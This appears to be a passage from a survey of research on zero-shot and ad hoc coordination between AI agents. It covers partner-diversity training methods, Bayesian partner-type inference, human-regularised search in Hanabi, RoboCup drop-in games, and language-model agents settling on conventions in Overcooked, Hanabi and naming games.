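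$$J(\rho, \rho) - \beta\,J(\rho, \rho'),$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises a good score with the existing partner.

Sabotage may be the easiest way to get a high value. Suppose a cook steps left twice at the start of each game, then blocks the pot unless its partner has done the same. It gets a perfect score with its own copy and zero with any other partner, even one that cooks the same way. An agent that trains with this cook learns a secret handshake that doesn't help it play with people.

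CoMeDi tries to prevent this sabotage through what *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes as mixed-play regularisation. Some practice games begin with a mixture of moves by the agent's own partner and by a stranger. The agent's own partner then takes over, and the agent earns a reward for finishing well. An unfamiliar position is therefore no longer a reliable sign that the agent should sabotage the game. The approach in the 2024 paper is instead to train a generative model on a population. The designer can then draw new partners from the model and adjust them with a small amount of human data.

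ROTATE creates new partners while the main agent is still learning. It looks for competent partners with whom the agent does much worse than it could, measured by the regret

$$J\big(\mathrm{BR}(\rho), \rho\big) - J(\pi, \rho),$$

where $\mathrm{BR}(\rho)$ is the best response to $\rho$, the policy that scores highest with that partner. A partner who could earn 150 with a good teammate but earns 20 with the agent has a regret of 130. A partner who earns 10 with everyone has a regret of zero, so the method doesn't waste training on it. The cook with the handshake would have a high regret, however, so this method needs protection against sabotage too.

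*JaxAHT* (2026) compared these methods on two versions of a foraging game, two Overcooked kitchens and a small version of Hanabi. It gave each method the same training budget and tuned it separately for each task, with up to 140 settings. No method was best on every task, but ROTATE, Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi each led on at least one. COLE, which concentrates training on the least compatible partners, was often the weakest. The older Fictitious Co-Play and TrajeDi did better than expected, and *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may not have controlled computation as carefully.

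The same study found that agents trained with many partners sometimes scored higher with a test partner than a specialist trained with that partner alone. A partner can be so hard to learn from that practice with others helps more. In such cases, methods that treat the specialist as the best response to that partner underestimate regret.

#### Disturbing the partner's moves

Interfering with one partner's actions also adds variety and takes less computation. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) first trained 30 Hanabi agents and tried all 900 ways of pairing them. They measured how often an agent's test partner would have chosen the same action as its training partner. This similarity correlated with the cross-play score, with coefficients of 0.87 to 0.91.

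They then replaced the partner's chosen action with a random one 20% of the time during the last fifth of training. Cross-play scores between runs rose from 13.55 to 15.72 for independent Q-learning, from 7.70 to 11.38 for value decomposition networks, and from 14.12 to 14.70 for the Simplified Action Decoder, though this last gain is smaller than its standard error. Scores with agents trained by other algorithms also rose but stayed below 14 out of 25. Random errors make an agent depend less on its partner's exact habits, but they don't show it any other sensible convention.

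### Varying the kitchen

In 2025, Kunal Jha and colleagues introduced Cross-Environment Cooperation, which trains a single agent by self-play in randomly generated kitchens instead of one fixed kitchen. Memorising a sequence of moves helps little when the pots and counters keep changing, so the agent has to learn habits that work more widely. The researchers found that this also helped it cooperate with people, even though it had only played with itself.

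But training in new surroundings does not remove every arbitrary choice. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested the method on a foraging task in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. The agents coped well when the goals moved, but when the partner was new as well, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

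Zhang and colleagues' method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, combines the two kinds of variety. It trains several agents across many kitchens, keeps early, middle and late versions of each, and then trains a new agent with all of them, again across many kitchens. Jha and colleagues had tried a similar combination without success. Zhang and colleagues added a second task, in which the network predicts the next state of the game. The network has to anticipate its partner's move to predict well, and scores fell when they removed the task.

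The trained network's memory contained information about the partner's skill, and the agent changed its behaviour accordingly. In one position, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, because it could expect the partner to add more. With a weaker partner, it more often used the other pot, where one more onion would complete a soup.

In a study with 73 people in two kitchens, Cross-Environment Co-Play scored higher than five other methods, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in those kitchens, while four of the other methods had. The variety of its training partners, measured by $D$, averaged 0.30, compared with 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.43 for CoMeDi, so a larger $D$ does not necessarily make a population more useful.

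#### State-Blocked Coordination

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, produce different partners without building new kitchens. They penalise a partner for entering certain states, so it has to find another way to do the same task. In the simplest version, with $\tilde S$ for the blocked states, its reward is

$$\tilde R(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') - \alpha\,\mathbf{1}\big[s' \in \tilde S\big].$$

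In the experiments, the penalty also applies near a blocked state and grows as the partner approaches it.

A main agent and a partner policy learn at the same time. The partner receives a list of blocked states and learns to work around them. The main agent receives the ordinary reward but not the list, and plays half its games with copies of itself and half with the partner. Blocking the only onion pile would make the partner useless, so the program estimates the loss $\Delta V$ from blocking each state and chooses states with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta \Delta V}$. It starts with $\beta$ at 0, which makes all states equally likely to be chosen, and raises it to 1 during training.

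In one test, four agents start in the middle of a grid and each has to reach a different goal. There are 24 ways to assign the goals, and ordinary self-play picks one arbitrarily. State-Blocked Coordination scored 982 in self-play and 957 in cross-play. The next-best method, Fictitious Co-Play, scored 987 in self-play but only 236 in cross-play.

The cross-play scores in four Overcooked kitchens were:

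| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| MEP | 83 | 143 | 205 | 43 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| Cross-Environment Cooperation | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| State-Blocked Coordination | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

In Counter Circuit, the score fell from 168 to 38 when training left out the blocked partners, and to 69 when it left out the agent's own copies. Forty people played one-minute games with the agents. State-Blocked Coordination scored highest in all five kitchens, had the fewest collisions with people per delivery, and received the best ratings for smooth teamwork.

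Kang and colleagues tuned their method separately for each environment and used published implementations of the competing methods, which may have favoured their own. Kang's group and Zhang's group each found their own method best, and neither tested the other's.

### Inferring the partner's type

An agent can also keep an explicit list of partner types and work out during play which one it has met. If $b_t(k)$ is the probability of type $k$ after step $t$, and $\pi_k$ is the policy that this type follows, Bayes' theorem gives

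$$b_t(k) = \frac{b_{t-1}(k)\,\pi_k(a_t \mid \tau_t)}{\sum_{j} b_{t-1}(j)\,\pi_j(a_t \mid \tau_t)}.$$

Here $a_t$ is the partner's action and $\tau_t$ the history on which the partner acted. The agent then chooses the option with the highest expected return:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_k b_t(k)\,Q_k(a)$$

Suppose a newcomer in a kitchen expects one of three types of cook. A loader mostly brings onions to the pot, a server mostly plates and serves soup, and a beginner does a bit of everything. They choose their next action with these probabilities:

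| Partner's action | Loader | Server | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up an onion | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Picks up a plate | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Stands still | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The newcomer can serve, load, or do the whole job alone. The team will then deliver this many soups:

| Newcomer's plan | With a loader | With a server | With a beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Load | 1 | 10 | 3 |
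| Do everything | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At first each type is equally likely. Serving yields 4.0 soups on average, loading 4.7 and doing everything 5.0, so the newcomer starts by doing everything.

The partner then picks up an onion. The newcomer multiplies its prior probabilities for the loader, the server and the beginner by 0.8, 0.1 and 0.4 respectively, then rescales them to get 62%, 8% and 31%. Serving is now worth 6.8 soups, and the newcomer switches to it.

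Next, the partner stands still. The new factors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which change the probabilities to 31%, 8% and 62%. The value of serving falls to 4.3 soups, and the newcomer goes back to doing everything.

The calculation can mislead the newcomer when the real partner's type isn't on the list. Suppose the partner picks up onions but leaves them on a counter for someone else to load. After two onions, the newcomer is 79% sure that it has met a loader and expects 8.3 soups from serving, so it waits with a plate beside an empty pot. The formula leaves no probability for an unlisted type, because the probabilities of the listed types always add up to 1.

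The choice rule also ignores the value of learning more about the partner. A newcomer with many games ahead might try a plan that scores less at first because the partner's response would reveal its type. In games with hidden information, the agent also has to consider what the partner could see. A Hanabi player needs a joint belief over partner types and its own possible hands, since whether a partner of a given type would have given a hint depends on cards the player cannot see.

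#### Known types and changing teams

Samuel Barrett and colleagues' PLASTIC (2017) builds its list of teammate types from earlier teammates. One version learns a model of each former team's behaviour and plans using a weighted mixture of the models. Another version learns a separate policy for playing with each former team, then selects the policy for the team that the current one most resembles. PLASTIC reduces a type's weight more gently than Bayes' theorem would, to avoid discarding the right type after one surprising move.

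In some settings, teammates also come and go during the task. Graph-based policy learning, which Arrasy Rahman and colleagues introduced in 2021, represents the team as a graph with one node for each agent currently present. The network estimates each teammate's type from its recent behaviour, predicts its action probabilities $\hat\pi_j$, and averages the value of joint actions over those predictions:

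$$\bar Q(a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} Q(a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \hat\pi_j(a_j)$$

Here $a_i$ is the agent's own action and $a_{-i}$ the actions of everyone else. The same network handles every node and every pair of nodes, so it works for teams of different sizes. Claus and Boutilier's agents used a similar average and got stuck in the climbing game, but there the partner's behaviour changed as both agents learned. The average is more reliable when teammates do not adapt.

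In N-agent ad hoc teamwork, which Caroline Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, a designer controls several members of the team instead of one. For example, a company might send three robots to a warehouse where several other robots already work. The three can train together and agree on conventions, but they still have to adapt to the other robots.

#### Specialists chosen by theory of mind

An agent that trains with a large population may learn a compromise strategy that works tolerably with everyone. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a signalling game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and plays one of four actions. Bob then either guesses the number, scoring 1 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or passes and scores 0. Either way, he is then told the number.

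If Alice always uses the same code, with one action for each number, Bob needs to see only three different numbers to know the whole code. If he passed those three times and guessed the rest of the time, he would score about 13 out of 16. Yet the single agent that Ni and colleagues trained with a growing population of Alices had more difficulty adapting as the population grew.

An alternative is to keep several specialists. The designer first groups the training partners by how well they play together, then trains one specialist for each group. The similarity between two teams $A$ and $B$ is their cross-play score divided by the average of their self-play scores, so teams that score 200 with their own partners and 100 with each other have a similarity of 0.5.

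To choose among the specialists, the agent uses networks that predict a partner's next aim, such as fetching an onion or delivering a dish. One network is trained on all the partners, and each of the others is trained on one group. The agent picks the specialist for the group whose network makes predictions closest to the general network's. At the start of a game, it has no information about its partner, so it begins with a random specialist.

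Across seven Overcooked kitchens, this method scored higher on average than a single agent trained with the same ten partners, and it matched or beat that agent in six. In the hardest kitchen, its advantage grew as the population increased from 5 to 75 partners. A competing method that used Bayesian updates over the groups chose the ideal partner's action more often but scored lower overall. The researchers did not test with human partners.

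*JaxAHT* suggests that separate partner models are useful mainly when the task has distinct roles. LIAM and MeLIBA, two methods that infer a summary of the partner's behaviour, brought little or no benefit in the foraging game and did clearly worse than ordinary PPO in small Hanabi. In Overcooked, however, MeLIBA did much better than PPO. An ordinary network with memory can learn to track its partner when the reward depends on doing so, and the extra prediction task may then compete with learning to play well.

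### Adapting over several games of Hanabi

Recognising a known type takes a few observations, but learning to play with a truly new partner can take far longer. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, let trained Hanabi agents continue learning with fixed partners from other methods. They measured the points lost along the way, which they call adaptation regret:

$$R_T = T\,C^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} C^t\right]$$

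$C^t$ is the score in game $t$, $T$ is the number of games, and $C^*$ is the highest possible score, 25. An agent that always scores 15 loses 10 points per game. One that scores 5 for 1,000 games and 23 afterwards loses more at first, but has lost fewer points in total after more than 2,250 games.

All the agents needed millions of games to adapt well. Off-Belief Learning eventually reached the highest scores, but independent Q-learning adapted to most partners just as quickly. With the most varied partners, both started at the same level. Independent Q-learning was ahead after 20,000 games, but Off-Belief Learning had overtaken it by 200,000. Better settings for the learning rate and the stored practice games helped, but every method still needed at least thousands of games to adapt well.

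These agents adapted by continuing their original training, in which each game changes the network's weights only slightly. That training had not rewarded fast learning. An agent that selects from strategies it already has can be much faster. *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination* (2022) used a posterior over a list of known strategies and tested it with seven Hanabi policies that were not on the list. The agent kept the strategy it had reached at the end of its first successful game, and with four games it came close to the maximum reward in the test. As Nekoei and colleagues point out, this approach needs the list to include a policy similar to the partner's.

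Dizdarević and colleagues later added a version of the problem in which agents learn before play from a small sample of human games. An agent trained with a model that imitated those games still scored lower than one trained by Off-Belief Learning. A 2026 benchmark by Yuheng Jing and colleagues tests whether networks can adapt to new teammates through memory alone, without changing their weights. The programs that Chirra and colleagues obtained from language models can also settle on a convention during a game of OvercookedV2.

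### Search with an estimated partner

Search from an agreed blueprint relies on the partner's exact policy to interpret past actions and simulate replies. A player who has records of human games can instead estimate the partner's policy with a network trained to imitate people.

Both uses become unreliable in positions that people rarely reach. An unrestricted search can make this worse because it looks for the move with the highest estimated value, and that estimate may be high only because the imitator predicts the partner's response badly. A real partner may also interpret a strange hint by human conventions and make the wrong play.

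Human-regularised search therefore keeps the chosen move close to what a person might do. Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues developed it in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2022). The searcher picks the action probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{human}}\big),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ is from the imitator's probabilities. The solution is

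$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{human}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

This has the same form as mirror descent search, with the human imitator in place of the blueprint.

Suppose that in some position people give an ordinary hint 70% of the time, discard 29% of the time and give an odd hint 1% of the time. The search estimates that these moves lead to 18.0, 18.2 and 18.6 points, respectively. Ordinary search would pick the odd hint. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the new probabilities are 41%, 47% and 12%, so discarding is the most likely choice. With $\lambda = 0.1$, they are 10%, 31% and 59%, so the odd hint is the most likely. The right value of $\lambda$ depends on how much the designer trusts the estimates.

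Hengyuan Hu, David Wu and colleagues applied the idea to Hanabi in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022). They first used regularised search to turn an imitator into a better model of human players at several skill levels. They then trained an agent to play with this model, again penalising moves a human would be unlikely to make, and added regularised search during actual games. In ad hoc games with a varied group of people, the agent did better than expert players did. Experts also played repeatedly with this agent and with one trained simply as a best response to an imitator, and they did better with this agent.

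The method needs many recorded games from people like the future partners. It also gives up the guarantee that search does no systematic harm.

### Pick-up football with robots

Stone and colleagues proposed testing ad hoc teamwork at RoboCup, the international robot football competition. Teams normally spend months tuning how their own robots pass and divide up positions. In the proposed pick-up games, robots from different groups would form a team without preparing together. A good player would notice that its team had no goalkeeper and take that role, or go to the ball more often if its teammates were weak.

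RoboCup began holding such games, called drop-in player challenges, in 2013, both in simulation and with real NAO humanoid robots. Each group supplied a player, and the organisers mixed the players into different teams over a series of games. They compared players by their teams' average goal difference, and in the games with real robots, human judges also scored each robot's teamwork.

The games showed that physical robots with separately written software could play on the same side, but they are a noisy measure of how well the robots cooperated. A fast robot that kicks reliably improves its side's results even if it ignores its teammates. Patrick MacAlpine and Stone later proposed measures intended to separate teamwork from individual skill. Real matches are also slow to run, so each robot plays with only a few combinations of teammates. The robots also started with some agreement, because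 they shared the rules and usual positions of football, and the organisers provided a common message format for information such as the ball's position.

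## Language-model agents and conventions stated in words

Language models are trained on a large amount of human writing before they play any game, so two agents that have never played together still share many associations with the words in a game's description. Other-Play is designed to ignore these associations. Language models can also read an agreement written by someone else.

### Focal points

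The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people can often match a stranger's choice by picking the option that stands out, which he called a focal point. Two people who have to name the same number between 1 and 100 often say 1, 50 or 100, although any number would work if both chose it. If two strangers had to pull the same one of ten levers, and the levers were identical except for a red arrow painted on one, they would probably both pull that one.

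In 1994 Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested this idea with questions that have many acceptable answers, such as naming a flower. Some people gave any answer they liked, while others tried to give the same answer as an unseen partner. Answers in the second group matched far more often, so people in that group were not just writing down the first thing that came to mind.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, put questions of this kind to more than 20 language models. They compared the answers with those of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham from an earlier experiment. Their measure builds on the coordination index, which is the chance that two randomly chosen participants give the same answer:

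$$CI = \sum_{j} \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of participants and $m_j$ is the number who chose option $j$. If 50 people split 25, 15, 5 and 5 over four options, the index is 0.35, compared with 0.25 on average for random choice.

When told simply to pick an answer, the models matched more often than people did. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as the people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than those in Nottingham. That they matched without being told to coordinate suggests that they have similar tendencies, not that they reason about a partner. Longer reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on the list, which does not help players coordinate when the order is random.

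Models from the same family matched more often than mixed groups. Prompting models to choose the option most culturally relevant to people raised mixed groups to the human level or above. The main comparison used open models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Attention as a shared signal

When nothing stands out, people can make something stand out by looking at it. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives neural-network agents a similar ability without using language. In its method, MATE, each agent's network produces an attention map, a grid of weights over the parts of its input image, and the agent's partner receives this map as an extra input one step later.

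The agents train with Other-Play and an additional loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MATE}} = -\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\sum_{e} q^j_t(e)\,\log p^i_t(e)$$

Here $p^i_t(e)$ is the share of agent $i$'s attention that falls on object $e$ at step $t$, and $q^j_t(e)$ is larger the sooner partner $j$ will focus on that object. The loss therefore rewards an agent for attending to objects its partner is about to focus on, but not when both attend to the same empty patch of background.

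In the test game, two players have seven steps to watch each other's attention before each privately picks one of five cards. They earn 1 if they pick the same card, so random choice earns 0.2 on average. Agents trained by ordinary self-play matched perfectly with their training partners but only at chance with strangers. Other-Play agents stayed at chance with both, because the method removes conventions about colour and position without replacing them. MATE agents scored 0.87 with their training partners and 0.82 with strangers. Their score with strangers fell to chance when the researchers removed Other-Play, the partner's map or the additional loss.

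The advantage was less clear in OvercookedV2. In the simple demo kitchen, MATE averaged 132 in cross-play, compared with 125 for independent PPO with a large entropy bonus and 117 for Other-Play. The last two figures have standard errors above 10. The cooks' views overlapped for only about two-thirds of each game, which limited what attention could convey.

MATE also depends on an agreement, because both designers have to build agents that broadcast their attention in the same format. Training requires a program that detects the relevant objects. Benintendi and colleagues did not test MATE with people.

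### Nine small games

Hayler and colleagues studied language models in nine small games, each built around one coordination problem. A text agent reads the rules and its own observations, then chooses each action directly. A code agent reads only the rules and writes a program for both players in a single pass. The researchers told both kinds of agent in the prompts that they would play with independently developed partners.

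In the Cat and Dog game, using the light can earn or lose 10 points, while removing the barrier guarantees 5. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, but then used "on" for a cat as the usual choice. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" as a natural warning of a dog.

Hayler and colleagues also put each position to the models 100 times. Several models turned on the light regardless of which animal they saw, so the signal gave Bob no information. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did best. They usually removed the barrier as Alice and ended the game as Bob if they saw only a signal. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when the prompt said that its partner was an identical copy. In the other identical-copy runs, it turned on the light for both animals. It acted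 as if the copies shared a natural code, although it had no consistent one.

The code agents often matched the animals and the light by putting each pair in order. Some put cat before dog and "on" before "off", so "on" meant cat. Others read "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which reversed the code. Translation can also reverse it, because the German word for dog, *Hund*, comes alphabetically before the word for cat, *Katze*. Gemini 3 Pro's programs always matched one another and scored 10, but they averaged −1.6 when paired with other models' programs.

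Shared associations worked much better in one version of Tiny Hanabi than in the original. Player 1 can take a safe 8 or use actions A and C as a code for cards 1 and 2, which earns 10 if player 2 reads it correctly. When both codes were equally good, nearly all the programs used A for card 1 and C for card 2, and programs from different models averaged 9.5 together. A method based only on the structure of the game would choose the safe 8. In the original version, only the reverse code, C for card 1 and A for card 2, can always earn 10. Some programs used it and others kept to alphabetical order, so the average for programs from different models fell to 6.5.

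The same conflict appeared when one lever gave a reward of 1.01 and another had a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the lever with the higher reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Agents could coordinate using either rule if they all followed the same one.

### Agreeing on a principle

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a coordination-friendly definition, a short text that every agent receives in every game. It serves the same purpose as a shared learning rule but is stated in words. Their handwritten version tells the agent to avoid actions that depend on an arbitrary convention. It has the agent ask whether a different signalling code would have worked equally well, and whether two players in identical positions could swap roles.

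In Cat and Dog, the first question rules out the light. Text agents given the definition removed the barrier in every pairing tested and scored 5. Examples of good play from three other games did not have the same effect. For code agents, the definition raised the average score between different models from −0.5 to 4.5.

The definition also lowered some scores. One of the nine games repeats a problem like Cat and Dog for ten rounds, so the players can learn a code from their early results. Grok 4.1 Fast, playing with a copy of itself, averaged 95.8 out of 100 without the definition, but with it took the safe 5 in every round and scored 50. In the version of Tiny Hanabi where alphabetical order worked well, the average score between code agents fell from 9.5 to 7.1.

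The question about roles can also leave both players waiting. In another game, two players must cross a fragile bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. The definition greatly reduced collapses for Grok 4.1 Fast, but the failure rate rose from 14% to 30% because the players often waited for each other to go first.

An automated search found a definition about a third as long. Under this definition, agents should prefer actions that still make sense for several interpretations a partner might have. It improved Grok's results further but brought only modest gains between other models.

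### Coding agents that revise their policies

Chirra and colleagues gave newer models more time and a way to test their work. Each coding agent had two hours to write a policy as a program, run it in practice games and revise it. It had no access to the internet or the simulator's source code, and never saw another run's program. The researchers told each agent to write a policy that would play well with independently written partners, but the agent could practise only with its own programs. They also worded the prompt differently for each run, so that agents could not coordinate by reacting to the same phrase.

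These are the results in the six OvercookedV2 kitchens, with self-play followed by cross-play for the two strongest models:

| Kitchen | Best earlier method in the study, cross-play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 46 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 83 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 7 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 23 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |
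| Demo, simple | 112 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo, wide | 62 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |

Both models also led in Yokai. In the 16-card version, their programs averaged 8.0 in cross-play, while independent PPO scored zero even in self-play.

The programs show how two strangers can settle on a signal during a game. In one of GPT-6 Astra's programs for a test-time kitchen, the cook who sees the recipe places objects on counters as markers and records which ingredient the partner adds to the pot after each one. The cook reuses markers that led to the right ingredient and clears the record if the partner starts to read a marker differently. If the markers change while a dish is under way, the partner's side of the program treats the change as a correction and can put the finished dish aside instead of delivering it.

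One of Claude Fable 5.1's programs switches to another pattern of markers if the pot stays empty for 20 steps after a complete signal, or if the partner adds the wrong ingredient. It can switch up to four times in a game. If both players adapt, they could keep switching at the same time, but the high cross-play scores suggest that this seldom happened. The kitchen helps because it determines which cook has to send the signal and which has to read it.

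### Hanabi conventions in plain text

For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues also gave some agents the written H-Group conventions for beginners. Under these conventions, a partner should expect a player's next discard to be their oldest unhinted card. A hint that includes this card may be a warning to keep it. Most other hints mean that the player should play one particular card, and the conventions include rules for working out which.

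The agents then had to turn the text into a program that handled cases the examples did not cover. Their partners included the AH2AC2 bots and the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows these conventions:

| Agent | Cross-play between runs | With AH2AC2 bots | With Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no text | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with conventions | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
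| Claude Fable 5.1, no text | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid based on Claude Fable 5.1 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

The text raised Claude Fable 5.1's score with the Will-Hanabi bot by more than five points, bringing it close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. It did not help with the AH2AC2 bots, whose habits come from actual play rather than the beginners' text. Weaker models could not always use the text. GPT-5.6 Luna's self-play score fell from 13.82 to 1.54 when the model tried to follow the conventions.

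In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs also started a finesse in 43% of suitable positions with written conventions, compared with 0.35% without them. The team completed the finesse as intended in 32% of suitable positions, while a team of Will-Hanabi bots did so in 48%.

#### The hybrid objective

The programs followed conventions well but were weaker players than trained networks. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that keeps track of everything a long game has revealed. Networks with memory can learn to do this from billions of practice moves, but they have no direct way to read a convention. The hybrid method trains a network by self-play while a finished program nudges it towards the written conventions:

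$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hybrid}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a_{\text{code}} \mid \tau)\big]$$

The first term is the usual self-play loss. In the second, $a_{\text{code}}$ is the action the program would take after history $\tau$, and $\pi$ is the network's policy. If the network gives that action a probability of 0.5, the unweighted penalty is 0.7, and at 0.05 it is 3.0. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the network can still choose a different action when that action scores clearly better.

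The base algorithm was independent PPO with a large entropy bonus. Compared with that algorithm alone, the hybrids scored less than half a point lower in cross-play between runs and more than 17 points higher with the Will-Hanabi bot. They scored higher with the bot than the bot does with a copy of itself, presumably because the network is the stronger player. With four or five players, the hybrids did no better with the bot than the plain programs did. None of these tests included human players.

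### Why the two studies differ

Hayler and colleagues found that language models fail in very simple games, while Chirra and colleagues found that they beat every earlier method in OvercookedV2 and Yokai. The results differ partly because most of Hayler and colleagues' experiments used older models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Even when Chirra and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra write its program in one pass, it beat the strongest earlier learning method in nine of ten environments.

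Revision also improved cross-play over the agent's first attempt in all 30 combinations of model and environment, and over a program written in one pass in 25 of them. In Hanabi, GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 6.98 to 13.19, a far larger gain than that of the stronger GPT-6 Astra, which rose from 18.91 to 19.43.

Strong models and revision may not be enough in every game, though. Hayler and colleagues also tested two of the models from Chirra and colleagues' study as text agents in Cat and Dog. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier in at most 11% of trials. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at low reasoning effort but did in 74% of trials at high effort. Yet both models wrote compatible programs for the OvercookedV2 kitchens where a cook can give up some reward to reveal the recipe, which is a similar choice. Practice games may have helped there, and a cook who chooses badly has the rest of the game to recover,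 whereas Bob gets only one guess in Cat and Dog. Chirra and colleagues did not run their coding agents on the small games, so it is unclear whether those agents would remove the barrier.

### Is shared pretraining a prior agreement?

Zero-shot coordination assumes that designers have agreed only on a learning rule. Two copies of one language model share far more than that, and models from different companies were trained on much of the same text. The programs they write might match because the models memorized the same solution.

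Chirra and colleagues tested this by asking the models about the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens or describe their coordination problems, although its programs outscored every earlier method in them. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 named all six, but no model could draw a layout exactly. The researchers then designed two new kitchens. In one, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 74 in self-play and 66 in cross-play, while independent PPO scored 90 and 31. In the other, the programs scored 81 and 77, and PPO scored 80 and 36.

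Programs from different models also worked together. In every OvercookedV2 and Yokai setting tested, they scored higher than the best earlier method did when agents from its separate runs played together. The best pairing was GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1.

This evidence makes memorised solutions an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out shared habits. Two programs may both send a cook to the nearest pot because both models learned that this is sensible. Changing the kitchen or using a model from another company does not remove such habits. People also rely on shared habits with strangers, so these habits are useful as long as the future partner has them.

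Pretraining data can also contain the agreement itself. The models answered 83% to 89% of questions about the H-Group conventions correctly from memory, but applied the conventions correctly in only 42% to 75% of example positions. This knowledge probably explains why Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot before it was given any text, nearly ten points more than Off-Belief Learning.

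However, shared pretraining alone does not make agents compatible. When the same models were told to maximise self-play performance, they wrote programs that clashed, and the gap was larger for the stronger models. The instruction to prepare for a stranger therefore matters.

### Conventions in populations of language models

Agents that meet repeatedly can also develop a convention without being told to agree as a group. In the naming game, two randomly chosen agents each say a word, gaining points if the words match and losing points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last few meetings. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported in 2025 that populations of language models playing this game settle on a single word.

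The word a group agrees on is often less arbitrary than it looks. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied four models and 11 pairs of words. They recorded how likely each model was to say each word after every possible set of recent meetings, then used these probabilities to simulate very large groups. In small groups, early chance events could decide which word was chosen. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

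Agents' individual preferences do not reliably predict which convention a group adopts. Given the words "her" and "his", all four models started with nearly the same tendencies, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his". Two groups from different models could each agree perfectly among themselves and still use different words when they first met.

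*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that such a predetermined outcome is not a true norm, because repeated runs never produce the alternative. The outcome could still meet Lewis's requirement that a convention have a workable alternative, because Flint and colleagues found that in some cases the other word would be stable once established, even though large groups never reached it on their own.

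A group can also be too large to agree. According to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that language models can agree on an arbitrary choice between two options only in groups below a critical size, which depends on the model. Agents committed to a different word can also overturn an established convention. In one run described in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), six such agents converted a group of 24 after 162 meetings. The run was chosen as an illustration, so it does not show how often this happens.

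Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that these experiments cannot distinguish a new convention from something the models absorbed in training. The naming game has a large literature, and a model that recognises the game may reproduce the outcome described there. Two agents could coordinate in either case, but the distinction matters for predicting whether they would also agree in a situation that nobody has written about.

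### Coding agents as teammates

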